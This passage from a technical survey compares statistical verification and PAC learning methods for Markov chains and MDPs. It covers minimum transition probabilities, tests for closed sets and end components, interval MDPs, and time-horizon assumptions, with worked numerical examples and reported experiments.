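The first purpose matters, for example, when every observed transition from a state leads back to that state. Ashok and colleagues compute an upper bound U on the probability of reaching the goal. To be safe, they assume that any probability not covered by the lower limits leads straight to the goal. If the uncovered probability is e, then U = (1 − e)U + e, and for any positive e the only solution is U = 1. More samples shrink e but leave U at 1. Once the state has passed the counting test, the learner can treat it as closed and set U to 0.

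Daca and colleagues prove that the number of visits to each state needed to conclude that a set of states is closed does not grow with the size of the set. If the set is not closed, at least one of its states has an exit with probability p_min or more. After k visits to every state, the set can look closed only if all k visits to that state missed the exit, which happens with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. The column for one named exit therefore applies to any single set chosen in advance. Their example, with p_min = 0.01, uses about 500 visits to each state for 99% confidence, slightly more than the 459 in the table.

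The state with the fewest samples then determines how long the learner must wait. Suppose the operator services every degraded machine immediately and wants to show that the normal and degraded states form a closed set. Her 1,000 normal hours exceed the 459 required for a floor of 0.01. But they led to only 40 services, and an outcome with probability 0.01 has about a two in three chance of never appearing in 40 services. At this rate she needs roughly 11,500 normal hours to collect 459 services.

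The second purpose of the assumed minimum is to bound the number of samples needed, which the impossibility theorems show cannot be done when the learner knows nothing about the probabilities. In the mirror-image MDPs of Yang and colleagues, a learner that knows the decisive probability is at least 0.001 can plan for 2,302 samples and will see an informative transition with probability at least 0.9. Their lower bound is about 1,600 samples, so this plan is close to the best possible. This learner doesn't need to declare anything closed, because the transition it is waiting for certainly exists. In the example of Alur and colleagues, the failure may be impossible, so a learner that has seen no failure needs the assumed minimum to justify stopping at all.

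Akshay and colleagues certify that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. Their certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the target. To get these numbers, the learner builds a model from samples and computes the expected number of steps to the target from each state. The assumed minimum probability ensures that finitely many samples reveal the transitions that lead towards the target. It also gives an explicit limit on how inaccurate the model can be before the certificate could fail in the real system.

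Planning becomes much harder when the learner can start simulations only in the initial state, because it must reach each state-action pair before sampling it. Given the right actions, the floor guarantees only that a path of L possible transitions has probability at least p_min^L. In a system with ten states, the shortest path to a state can have nine transitions, so with a floor of 0.01 the guaranteed minimum is 10^(−18). Advance bounds of this kind grow exponentially with the number of states, and Daca and colleagues reject them as infeasible for large systems. Their method counts visits during each run and stops the run as soon as the set of states it has entered passes the test for being closed.

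## Verification algorithms that assume only the minimum probability

Researchers who design verification algorithms that assume only a minimum transition probability argue that this assumption is less demanding than the alternatives. When the number of steps is unlimited, a learner needs a rule for when to stop a simulation that has not reached the goal, and every such rule relies on some knowledge of the system.

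According to Daca and colleagues, some earlier rules for Markov chains required the whole transition graph, so that the learner could work out which states have no path to the goal. Others required the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which determines how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the chain is likely to be. Computing this eigenvalue is as hard as solving the verification problem.

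Ashok and colleagues make a similar case for MDPs. They compare knowing the floor with knowing the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. An earlier method with PAC guarantees required users to know the mixing time and the number of states, and to be able to restart simulations in any state. The floor is a single number that they think users can often find.

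This argument is about the amount of information assumed. Neither assumption is logically weaker, because a transition graph and a lower bound on the transition probabilities do not determine each other.

### Deciding that a run is trapped

Daca and colleagues illustrate their test for closed sets with a chain in which a run from state s reaches the goal r with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters a pair of states, t and u. One run that enters the pair visits s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u, u, t, taking four steps from t and four from u without leaving the pair. If u had a rare transition to r, a run moving between t and u would eventually take it, and the probability of reaching r would be 1 instead of 0.5.

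If the minimum transition probability is 0.01, a run can miss an exit four times in a row with probability up to 0.99^4 ≈ 0.96, so this run provides almost no evidence that the pair is closed.

The algorithm has to find the suspicious set itself. As the run proceeds, the algorithm builds a graph of the transitions taken so far. If the run's latest states form a connected set with no arrow leading out, that set is the candidate. A run that starts in s0 and stays there for one step has the candidate {s0}. If it then moves to s1, the candidate disappears, and if it returns to s0, the new candidate is {s0, s1}. In a chain with |S| states, a run can produce at most 2|S| − 1 candidates.

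The bound of (1 − p_min)^k on the probability of missing an exit in k visits to each state holds for a set chosen before the run. But the algorithm chooses its candidate sets from the run itself. Applying the bound to the whole run would repeat the mistake modellers make when they apply the rule of three to whichever outcomes failed to appear. Daca and colleagues avoid this by counting only the visits that occur after a set has become the candidate. The steps taken from those visits did not influence the choice of set, so the bound applies to them.

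The algorithm must also require more visits for each successive candidate, because a run may pass through many false candidates before it reaches a closed set, and the algorithm could stop too early at any of them. If it always required 459 visits, the error for one candidate would be at most 1% when the minimum probability is 0.01. Over 100 false candidates, however, the probability of stopping at one of them could reach 63%.

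Giving the i-th candidate a tolerance of delta/2^i prevents this. With delta = 0.01 and a minimum transition probability of 0.01, the first candidate needs 528 visits to each state, the tenth needs 1,148, and the hundredth needs 7,355.

### From single runs to a probability

The algorithm records a success if a run enters a goal state, which is always correct. Otherwise, it records a failure once a candidate without a goal state collects enough visits, which is wrong with probability at most delta. The expected share of successes therefore lies between P − delta and P, where P is the true probability of reaching a goal state.

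The user then chooses a threshold, and a sequential test uses the successes and failures to decide whether P is above or below it. The test gives no guarantee if P is within a small margin of the threshold. The number of runs depends on this margin and the error tolerances, but not on the size of the chain. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision does not depend on the size of the population.

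They implemented the method in PRISM, a widely used verification tool, and tested it on standard models of protocols and fault-tolerant systems and on chains built to be difficult. The margin was 0.01, and delta was 0.001. They compared it with a method that ends each run with probability 0.0001 at every step, and with PRISM's numerical method, which analyses the whole model. Each method had 15 minutes and 5 GB of memory. Some of the results:

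| Model | States | Floor-based method | Random stopping | Numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bluetooth | over 569,000 | 5.0 s | 109.2 s | timed out |
| eql | 1,719 trillion | 31.4 s | timed out | timed out |
| brp | over 40 million | 89.2 s | 15.8 s | timed out |
| Chain with closed rings of 500 states | 6,002 | 431.0 s | 218.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Chain with many false candidates | 39 | timed out | timed out | 2.0 s |

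The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a model is for the method. The method handled a model with more than a thousand trillion states in half a minute, because runs end quickly and the only closed set is a single state. It failed on a chain with 39 states, where a run takes more than half a million steps on average, and each additional state roughly doubles that. Large closed sets also slow the method down, since the run has to visit every state in them hundreds of times.

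Random stopping is simpler and sometimes faster, but the user has to choose the stopping probability. When Daca and colleagues raised it to 0.001, the method gave a wrong answer on a 41-state version of the difficult chain. For chains like this, a safe stopping probability has to shrink exponentially as the number of states grows, and the user can calculate it only from the second-largest eigenvalue.

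### The price of planning for the worst case

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, had already used the minimum transition probability for the harder case of MDPs. They gave the first statistical method for unbounded properties of MDPs. Their learning algorithm also requires upper limits on the number of states and on the number of actions in a state.

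The learner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal from each state-action pair. Each upper bound starts at 1, and the learner always chooses an action with the highest upper bound. Once it has tried a pair m times, it averages the upper bounds of the m states that followed. If the average is clearly below the pair's current upper bound, it lowers that bound to the average plus a safety margin.

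End components can stall this process. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states, and the only way out leads to the goal with probability 0.5. Both states start with an upper bound of 1. Moving to the other state always looks better than leaving, because the other state's bound is also 1. The agent therefore keeps moving between them, and neither bound falls to the true value of 0.5. Brázdil and colleagues solve this by merging the states of an end component into one state, which keeps only the actions that can lead out.

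To find end components, the algorithm lets a run continue for 3i³ steps and collects the state-action pairs that occur more than i times. A lemma bounds the probability that this collection is not an end component. The bound contains the ratio of p_min to the maximum number of actions, raised to a power that grows with the number of states.

The operator's machine has just three states and no choice of action, yet with a floor of 0.01, the lemma gives 99% confidence only when i reaches about 39 billion. The run then takes about 1.7 × 10^32 steps. The method of Daca and colleagues needs 528 visits to each state of the first candidate.

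The difference arises because Brázdil and colleagues fix the length of the run in advance, so it has to be long enough for the worst system of the given size. Counting visits during the run allows it to end early on an easy system, but a run on a difficult one can still take a very long time. Daca and colleagues bound the expected time to get from one state to another in a closed set of B states by B/p_min^B steps.

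The value m causes a similar problem, because the learner has to try a state-action pair m times before it can change any bound. Ashok and colleagues calculate that even for a Markov chain with 12 states, at least one with four or more successors, the learner would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update.

Brázdil and colleagues did not test this algorithm, only a variant that is given the transition probabilities. A later version of the work, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, corrects the theory. One proof had applied a bound for independent events to dependent ones, and the original algorithm might never follow a near-optimal policy, contrary to what the paper claimed. The corrected algorithm's running time is impractical, but the new version presents it mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible.

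### Upper and lower bounds for decisions and games

Ashok and colleagues combined the two approaches into what they describe as the first practical algorithm for MDPs. It also handles stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach the goal, the other tries to prevent it, and each chooses the actions in some of the states. During learning, the algorithm has to control both players or rely on the opponent to play fairly, because the results would be worthless if she hid her best strategy until later.

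The learner counts how often each transition occurs. If a share f of the n samples of a state-action pair led to state t, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower estimate of the transition probability:

max(0, f − c), where c = √(ln(1/delta_T)/(2n)).

Here delta_T is the part of the error tolerance that belongs to this one transition. The lower estimates for a pair add up to less than 1, so some probability is left over, and the learner does not know where it goes. For the lower bound on reaching the goal, it assumes that the leftover probability never leads to the goal and values it at 0. For the upper bound, it assumes that the leftover probability leads straight to the goal and values it at 1. If T(t) is the lower estimate for state t, and L(t) and U(t) are the current bounds for that state, the new bounds for the pair are

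L = sum of T(t)·L(t), and U = sum of T(t)·U(t) + (1 − sum of T(t)).

In their example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5, and delta_T is 0.1. Suppose the learner has only five unrepresentative samples, one that led to the goal and four that led to the dead end. The margin c is 0.48, so the lower estimates are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end. The leftover probability of 0.68 could all belong to the goal, so the bounds on reaching the goal are 0 and 0.68. This interval is wide, but it contains the true value of 0.5.

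After 500 samples, the margin is 0.048. If half of the samples led to each outcome, both lower estimates are 0.452, so the leftover probability is 0.096 and the interval runs from 0.452 to 0.548. The earlier algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues would need more than a billion steps on this example before attempting its first update.

The upper bounds in this example depend on the learner having already established, by counting samples, that the dead end is closed. With a minimum probability of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, four samples are enough if they all return to the dead end.

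#### Lowering the bounds inside an end component

The test for end components adapts the counting rule for Markov chains. A set of states can be an end component even if some actions lead out of it, because the agent only has to be able to stay. The learner therefore tests only the actions that have not led out of the set in any sample. Ashok and colleagues combine the samples from all simulations, whereas the method for Markov chains restarts the count in every run.

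Once a set passes the test, the learner lowers the upper bounds of the set's states to the upper bound of the best exit for the player trying to reach the goal. If there is no exit, it lowers them to 0. For the two states whose exit reaches the goal with probability 0.5, the bounds drop from 1 to the upper bound of that exit, which approaches 0.5 as samples accumulate. In a game, the opponent may sometimes benefit from leaving the set too, so the learner first discards the opponent's actions that are already known to be bad for the opponent, then looks for end components among the remaining actions.

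Lowering the bounds too early can make them wrong. In another example by Ashok and colleagues, an action can lead to the goal, but the few samples so far have all led back into the set. The set therefore looks closed, and the learner would give its states an upper bound of 0 even though they can reach the goal. Requiring enough samples before lowering the bounds makes this error improbable.

#### Dividing the tolerance between rounds

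The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it runs a batch of simulations (10,000 in the experiments) and then computes new bounds from the counts. Each computation starts from the trivial bounds of 0 and 1, and the resulting bounds guide the choice of actions in the next batch. Since each round could produce a wrong model, the algorithm assigns the i-th round a tolerance of delta/2^i, which it divides among the possible transitions in the part of the system it has explored.

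### A valid interval and a narrow one

Ashok and colleagues prove two theorems about this algorithm. By Theorem 1, the user can stop it at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − delta. The theorem does not limit the interval's width, so the interval may run from 0 to 1. After half an hour on their benchmarks, the width ranged from 0.0017 to 1.

The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap, though a small change closes it. The proof uses one tolerance for both kinds of error, on the grounds that an overlooked exit would contradict the lower estimates. With an assumed minimum probability of 0.1, this would require a margin c below 0.1, but the end-component test requires only enough samples to guarantee a margin of 0.23. A learner can therefore overlook an exit while all its lower estimates are correct. Counting the two errors separately at most doubles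 the total probability of error, so halving delta gives the guarantee stated in the theorem.

Theorem 2 states that the algorithm eventually produces an interval narrower than any epsilon the user chooses, provided each batch contains enough simulations. The proof requires this many samples of every relevant state-action pair:

n ≥ 32 · ln(2/delta_T) · |S|² · r² / (epsilon² · p_min^(2·|S|·r)).

Here r is large enough that taking more than r steps would raise the probability of reaching the goal by at most epsilon/4. With three states, a minimum transition probability of 0.01 and r = 10, the formula gives more than 10^120 samples. Ashok and colleagues call the number of simulations infeasible and the theorem mostly of theoretical interest.

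The proof also applies only to a variant with slightly wider confidence intervals. They recommend a faster version in practice but say it is unclear whether its bounds converge, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* repeats this caveat. This limitation is tolerable because users can see how wide the interval is when the algorithm stops. They could not see from the width that a narrow interval was wrong, so Theorem 1 is the more important of the two.

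### Why safety claims depend most on the floor

A learner can find a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without knowing that any set of states is closed. Suppose an operator simulates a fixed policy 1,000 times, stops each run after a convenient number of steps, and finds that 600 runs reached the goal. At 95% confidence, the policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.57. Continuing the runs could only add successes, so stopping them early cannot make this bound too high. The operator does not need to know a minimum transition probability, the transition graph or a limit on the number of states.

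In an MDP, the success rate of any one policy is a lower bound on the best policy's success rate. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* describes several statistical methods that try many policies and yield only lower bounds.

Counting failures can support the claim that a machine will eventually fail with probability at least 1%. Claiming that the probability is at most 1% is harder, because a run that has been safe for a million steps may fail at the next one. The learner can count a run as permanently safe only if it knows that the run has entered a closed set without dangerous states. This requires ruling out unseen exits from the set, and a learner that knows only the minimum transition probability uses it to do so.

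When the goal states in the method of Daca and colleagues are failures, the errors also make the system look safer than it is. If the learner wrongly classifies a set of states as closed, it counts a run that would have failed later as safe, so the estimated probability of failure is too low. Mistakes about closed sets never make the estimate too high, because the learner records a failure only when a run reaches one.

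Their experiments also show that the learner relies on the minimum probability more for some properties than for others. The model tandem has a closed set of more than 501,000 states. In its largest version, the test for reaching the goal took 3.4 seconds, because runs ended at the goal before the learner had to establish that any set was closed. For a property in linear temporal logic on the same model, the learner had to explore the closed set, and it timed out after 15 minutes. PRISM's numerical method needed 221 seconds.

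The operator can sometimes do without the floor if she knows from the design that certain states are final. If she scraps every machine that reaches a certain age, a scrapped machine cannot fail in service. A lower bound on the share of machines scrapped without failing then gives an upper bound on the share that fail. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that every closed set is a single state, which they say holds for most verification models. To find closed sets using the floor, the learner would have to store every state it visits and use part of its error tolerance on the tests, whereas ordinary statistical model checking needs only a small, constant amount of memory.

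Some lower bounds also depend on the assumed minimum probability. For the objective "return to the charging station infinitely often", judging a run successful requires identifying the closed set it ends in, because no finite run can show that the returns will continue. For such objectives, the estimate of Daca and colleagues can be wrong by delta in either direction. Counting runs alone also cannot show that a goal is certain to be reached. If all 1,000 runs reach it, the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.997.

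### Rewards, continuous time and several objectives

Researchers have extended these algorithms beyond discrete-time reachability. Two of the models that Daca and colleagues tested, including tandem, are continuous-time Markov chains, which stay in each state for a random length of time before moving to the next. Whether such a chain ever reaches a goal depends only on the order of the states it visits, so the same test works with a lower bound on the probability of each possible next state.

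They also estimate the mean payoff, which is the average reward per step over an infinite run. Once the learner has found a closed set, it continues the run until it has estimated the transition probabilities inside the set accurately enough. This needs far more data than showing that the set is closed. For a set of two states with a floor of 0.01, the formula with the tolerances from their experiments requires about 96 million visits to each state, compared with about 590 to show that the set is closed.

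The requirement is so high because the mean payoff is sensitive to relative errors in small probabilities. The permitted error in each estimate is proportional to the assumed minimum probability, and the number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of that error. Halving the minimum therefore roughly quadruples the number of visits, but only doubles the number needed to test for a closed set. In the experiments, the method usually took seconds on models whose closed sets are single states and timed out on both continuous-time models.

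*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* lists later work that learns a model from samples in the way Ashok and colleagues do. This work covers mean payoff in MDPs, continuous state spaces, games about tracking the flow of information, and environments that change over time. The 2026 certificates of Akshay and colleagues also rely on a minimum transition probability.

A learner with several objectives can reuse one set of samples. With probability at least 1 − delta, all the lower estimates and closed sets in the learned model are correct at once. Every bound that follows from them is then also correct, so the learner can compute bounds for ten goals without dividing delta by ten. If a user wants a policy that reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 and fails with probability at most 0.01, the learner needs a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal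 and an upper bound on the probability of failure. It has to look for closed sets only to get the upper bound.

Expected total rewards, such as the expected cost of repairs over a machine's lifetime, are harder to estimate because a single run can collect an unlimited amount. If one run in a million is very long, such runs can dominate the average without appearing in the sample. Budde and colleagues prove that a PAC guarantee is still possible for a Markov chain if the user knows a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities and upper bounds on the number of states and the reward in each state. Together, these bounds limit how much very long runs can contribute to the average.

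This limit is too loose to use, so Budde and colleagues treat the result as proof that a limit is possible. For practical work, they recommend a method that gives only a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is valid for any number of runs and approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. The operator would learn a minimum for the average repair cost but would have no upper limit for her budget.

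## Assuming the transition graph or another quantity instead

Engineers often know which transitions a system can make even when they don't know how probable they are. For example, the design of a pump shows that a blocked valve leads to overheating, but there may be no measurements of how often valves block. Many researchers therefore take the transition graph as given and learn only the probabilities. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) assume that the model omits impossible transitions, gives probability 1 to those that are certain, and includes all others with unknown positive probabilities, for which they assume no minimum.

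Knowing the graph removes the ambiguity of a zero count. Sudden failure is possible exactly when the graph has an arrow from normal to failed, however long the record without one. The operator can also find every closed set before taking any samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) points out that the graph alone determines from which states some policy satisfies an LTL objective with probability 1. The learner still has to work out how best to reach those states.

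The grey-box setting of Ashok and colleagues requires slightly less than the full graph. The learner knows how many successors each state-action pair has, but not which states they are. Once it has sampled a pair often enough to see that many successors, it knows the support for certain. If it has seen only two of three, it knows that one is missing but not which state it is, whereas a learner with the full graph would know. Their definition adds the number of successors to the black-box assumptions, so formally the learner also knows the floor, but it no longer needs the floor to decide whether a set is closed.

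Knowing the support also tightens the bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. The black-box algorithm assumes that any leftover probability leads straight to the goal for the upper bound, and never leads there for the lower bound. If the learner knows all the successors, it can instead use the highest of their upper bounds and the lowest of their lower bounds. Suppose an action leads to two states, from which the probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner has 250 samples of each and the leftover probability is 0.096, the black-box interval runs from 0.452 to 0.548, and the grey-box interval from 0.490 to 0.510.

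### Learning an interval MDP

When the transition graph is known, learning usually produces an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is an interval instead of a number. The learner computes these intervals from its counts as before, dividing the error tolerance among them. Suilen and colleagues divide it only among transitions whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, since the graph already shows which probabilities are 0 or 1.

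The learner finds a policy with robust value iteration. It starts with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state, then updates the values repeatedly. In each update, it assumes an adversary chooses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The adversary gives every successor its lower limit, then adds the remaining probability to the successor with the lowest value until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next lowest, and so on. The learner picks the action with the highest worst-case value.

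For example, the operator may want to know how likely a degraded machine is to recover before it fails. Her 200 observations include 36 recoveries and 4 failures, so the plain estimate is 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.05 divided among three transitions, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of 0.071 to 0.289 for recovering, 0.691 to 0.909 for staying degraded, and 0 to 0.129 for failing. In the worst case, the transition probabilities are 0.129 for failure and 0.071 for recovery, so the guaranteed probability of recovering before failing is 0.35.

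The lower limit of 0 for failure creates a problem for some objectives. If an interval includes 0, the adversary can delete the arrow and so change the graph. Suppose a robot has to return to its charging station infinitely often, and only one arrow leads back. The robot keeps returning with probability 1 if that arrow has any positive probability, but it never returns if the arrow has probability 0. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains that researchers who know the graph may therefore replace a lower limit of 0 with a sufficiently small positive number. This is unnecessary for reachability, because robust value iteration can handle intervals that include 0.

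The requirement that the replacement, eta, be "sufficiently small" matters when the objective also depends on the probabilities. If eta exceeds a transition's true probability, the interval for that transition is wrong, and more data will not correct it. Suppose that at each step a state leads to a good outcome with probability 0.000001, leads to a bad one with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. The true probability of eventually reaching the good outcome is about 0.1%. With eta at 0.0001 and about 320 million samples, enough for a Hoeffding margin of 0.0001, robust value iteration gives a false guarantee of about 9%.

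Suilen and colleagues say that eta need not be below the smallest true probability. That is reasonable for their main method, which can lower the limit later. But they also offer PAC intervals in which eta is a permanent lower limit, and claim that these contain the true MDP with the stated confidence. This claim holds only if eta is no larger than the smallest positive probability, so the PAC intervals do assume a minimum transition probability.

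### Intervals that new data can correct

The main method of Suilen and colleagues starts from a prior interval for each uncertain transition, by default from eta to 1 − eta. Each interval has a lower and an upper strength, which express how many samples the prior is worth. After N new samples of a state-action pair, k of which took the transition, both limits of the interval change by the rule

new limit = (n · old limit + k) / (n + N),

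where n is one of the two strengths. The rule uses the upper strength if the observed frequencies agree with the old limits and the lower strength if they conflict, so that conflicting data have more influence. Both strengths then grow by N.

In Suilen and colleagues' experiments, eta is 0.0001 and the strengths start at 5 and 10. With these values, if the operator's graph includes sudden failure, her 1,000 clean hours change the prior interval to one from 0.0000005 to 0.0099. The lower limit falls, but Suilen and colleagues prove that it can never reach 0, so the method never removes an arrow from the graph.

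An interval can also widen when new data contradict it. For example, one of three successors might have an interval of 0.1 to 0.2 with strengths of 100 and 1,000. If 50 of the next 100 samples go to this successor, and the other two stay within their limits, the interval becomes 0.136 to 0.35. The widening depends on the gap between the strengths. If they start at 5 and 10 and grow by the same amount, the gap soon becomes negligible relative to the strengths, and later contradictory data mostly move the interval instead of widening it.

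These intervals converge to the true probabilities, but they have no error tolerance and can be far too narrow. After 1,000 throws of a fair coin, processed in one batch, the interval is about 0.01 wide, while the share of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so the interval contains the true value only about 22% of the time.

Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning the model on six tasks, repeating each experiment 100 times. The four were their updated intervals, PAC intervals, single estimates, and the intervals of UCRL2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The updated intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy in every task, although the PAC intervals did about as well on two of them. On a chain of 30 states, bad early estimates led to wrong actions under three of the methods. The updated and PAC intervals recovered after about 100 simulated runs,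 and UCRL2 only after 100,000. Policies from the interval methods usually performed at least as well as predicted, while those from single estimates often performed worse than predicted.

When Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning, only the updated intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change. For this test they capped the strengths so old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely.

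The experiments provide little evidence about rare transitions. In the 30-state chain, the least likely transition has a probability of 0.05, and in the two betting games a bet wins with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The graph also stayed the same when the probabilities changed. The method has no interval for transitions outside the graph, so it cannot learn a transition that the modeller left out.

### Transitions linked by shared parameters

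Engineers sometimes know more than the transition graph. If ten valves come from the same production line, they may all block with the same unknown probability, so data about one valve are also data about the others. Schnitzer and colleagues use this kind of knowledge by assuming a parametric MDP, in which every transition probability is a known formula with a few unknown parameters.

Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is a weighted average of the two reliabilities, with known weights. Suppose the data show that the success probability is between 0.85 and 0.95 where only channel 1 matters, and between 0.7 and 0.8 where both channels count equally. The reliability of channel 2 must then be between 0.45 and 0.75. At a position that the rover has never visited, where channel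 1 has weight 0.2 and channel 2 has weight 0.8, the success probability must be between 0.55 and 0.77. If the interval for each position were learned separately, the success probability at the unvisited position could be anything from 0 to 1.

The learner keeps the parameter values that satisfy all such constraints. If the formulas are correct, this region contains the true values with probability at least 1 − delta. Finding the best policy for the worst parameters in the region is NP-hard in general, because the adversary has to use the same parameters everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of allowed models, for example by using the region to compute a narrower interval for each formula and then treating these intervals as independent. The guarantee remains valid because this gives the adversary more freedom.

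They tested the method in PRISM with 100,000 simulated runs per model and a confidence level of 99.9%. The comparison method also pooled the samples of transitions with identical formulas, but otherwise treated their intervals separately. The table gives the bounds on the value of the best policy for the smallest version of four models:

| Model | Quantity | Separate intervals | Intervals narrowed by shared parameters |
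|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Probability | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft | Probability | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game | Expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Engagement | Expected reward | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45 |

On the rover model, the narrower bounds took 115 seconds to compute instead of 92. A tighter version of the method, which lets the adversary choose different parameters for each state-action pair, exceeded the two-hour limit on the same model.

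If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, either the formulas are wrong or the data are unusual. A correct model produces this outcome with probability at most delta. When it occurs, the learner can use separate intervals instead. Agreement between the formulas and the data is weaker evidence that the formulas are right, because a model that lacks a rare transition fits the data until that transition occurs.

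The two methods differ in what they assume about unseen transitions. Suilen and colleagues assume that every uncertain transition in the graph has a positive probability. Schnitzer and colleagues allow the formula for a transition's probability to equal 0 for some parameter values, for example when a channel is perfectly reliable, so an unseen transition may be possible or impossible. Neither method accounts for the possibility that a transition can occur when the formulas set its probability to 0 for all parameter values.

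### A rare exit on a known graph

Even a perfectly accurate graph may not help the learner much. For example, a system might stay in its initial state with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise move to a good or a bad final state. The learner knows that these three transitions are possible, but not p or the fraction g of exits that lead to the good state. The learner can infer from the graph that the system eventually leaves the initial state with probability 1, but the probability of reaching the good state is g, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

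Only exits give information about g. If p is one in a million, the learner has only a 63% chance of seeing an exit in a million steps. A single exit to the good state shows only that g is at least 0.05, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 exits, or about 185 million steps, to estimate g to within 0.1 at the same confidence. A learner that doesn't know p cannot calculate the number of steps in advance.

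The impossibility theorem therefore still applies when the graph is known. In the mirror-image MDPs of Yang and colleagues, a learner could tell from the graph which action leads to the goal. But the two graphs become identical if both actions can lead to either final state. Suppose that when the agent leaves the start state, one action takes it to the goal 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the two MDPs differ in which action is which. Until the agent leaves the start state, the learner has no evidence about which MDP it faces, and no policy comes within 0.4 of the optimum in both. For any epsilon below 0.4, the learner needs at least ln(2·delta)/ln(1 − p) samples, as before.

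Svoboda and colleagues prove a related lower bound and state that it holds even for a known graph. In their construction, a long random walk leads to a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Their graph records only which states can follow one another, not which action connects them. A learner that also knew the support of each state-action pair would know which action to choose. The example would still work against such a learner if both actions could lead to both outcomes, with unknown probabilities.

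A learner that knows the transition graph can thus be certain which sets of states are closed, but the graph, unlike a minimum transition probability, does not bound the number of samples needed. In the rare-exit example, a learner that knew both the graph and p_min would know that each of the two exits has a probability of at least p_min, so p is at least 2·p_min. It could then plan how many steps to wait for enough exits.

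### Assuming a time limit on what matters

Other researchers assume a quantity that measures time. The error bound is Hm, where H is a number of steps and m is the probability of an overlooked transition at a single step. Assuming a minimum transition probability keeps this bound small by bringing m to 0. Assuming a time-based quantity instead gives a finite H after which almost nothing can change the result, so m only has to be small compared with 1/H.

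*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives a PAC algorithm of this kind. The samples, time and memory it needs grow polynomially with the size of the MDP, the size of the automaton that represents the objective, the required accuracy and confidence, and a finite time horizon. In later work, Ashok and colleagues say that users of the algorithm must know the mixing time, while Svoboda and colleagues say that they must know the transition graph.

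For reachability, the relevant version of the mixing time is a horizon T by which the probability of having reached the goal is within epsilon of the probability of ever reaching it. In the rare-exit example, T is about 3.9 million steps when p is one in a million, half of all exits lead to the good state, and epsilon is 0.01. To know T, the user must already know roughly how rare the exits are. Ashok and colleagues add that T can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP, so an algorithm that is polynomial in T can still be impractical.

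*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* uses the epsilon-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to match, with high probability, the recurrent behaviour of an infinite one. For a robot that has to keep returning to its charging station, the run must be long enough to show whether the returns continue. The number of samples is polynomial in the recurrence time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/epsilon and 1/delta. The bound covers every LTL objective, whereas a fixed deadline would change the meaning of "infinitely often". In the rare-exit example, a run needs about 4.6 million steps to have a 99% chance of reaching a final state, so the recurrence time also depends mainly on p.

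#### Expected conditional distance

Svoboda and colleagues propose a quantity, the expected conditional distance, that they say users can choose without knowing anything about the system. For a given policy, it is the average number of steps a run takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. Despite its name, the average includes these unsuccessful runs. If a policy reaches the target after 100 steps half the time and never reaches it otherwise, its expected conditional distance is 50.

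If this distance is at most ℓ, then by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching the target after more than k steps is at most ℓ/k. A learner that stops every run after ℓ/epsilon steps therefore misses at most epsilon of the success probability. With ℓ = 100 and epsilon = 0.01, it can stop after 10,000 steps.

Given ℓ, the algorithm of Svoboda and colleagues finds a policy within epsilon of the best policy whose distance is at most ℓ. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in ℓ, the numbers of states, actions and target states, 1/epsilon and 1/delta. Their lower bound shows that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. For a distance of one million and an allowed failure probability of 0.1, any learner will, with probability at least 10%, output a wrong policy about 400,000 times. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, by Asadi, Chatterjee and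 Kebis, extends the approach to two-player turn-based games.

The guarantee holds for any ℓ the user picks, but ℓ determines which policies are allowed. In the earlier example, a risky route reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9, and a safe route always reaches it in 100. Their distances are 9 and 100. If the user sets ℓ to 50, always taking the safe route is not allowed, and the best permitted policy chooses between the routes at random and succeeds with probability 0.945. To get a near-optimal policy for reachability without a time limit, the user needs an ℓ at least as large as the smallest distance among the optimal policies, which depends on the system.

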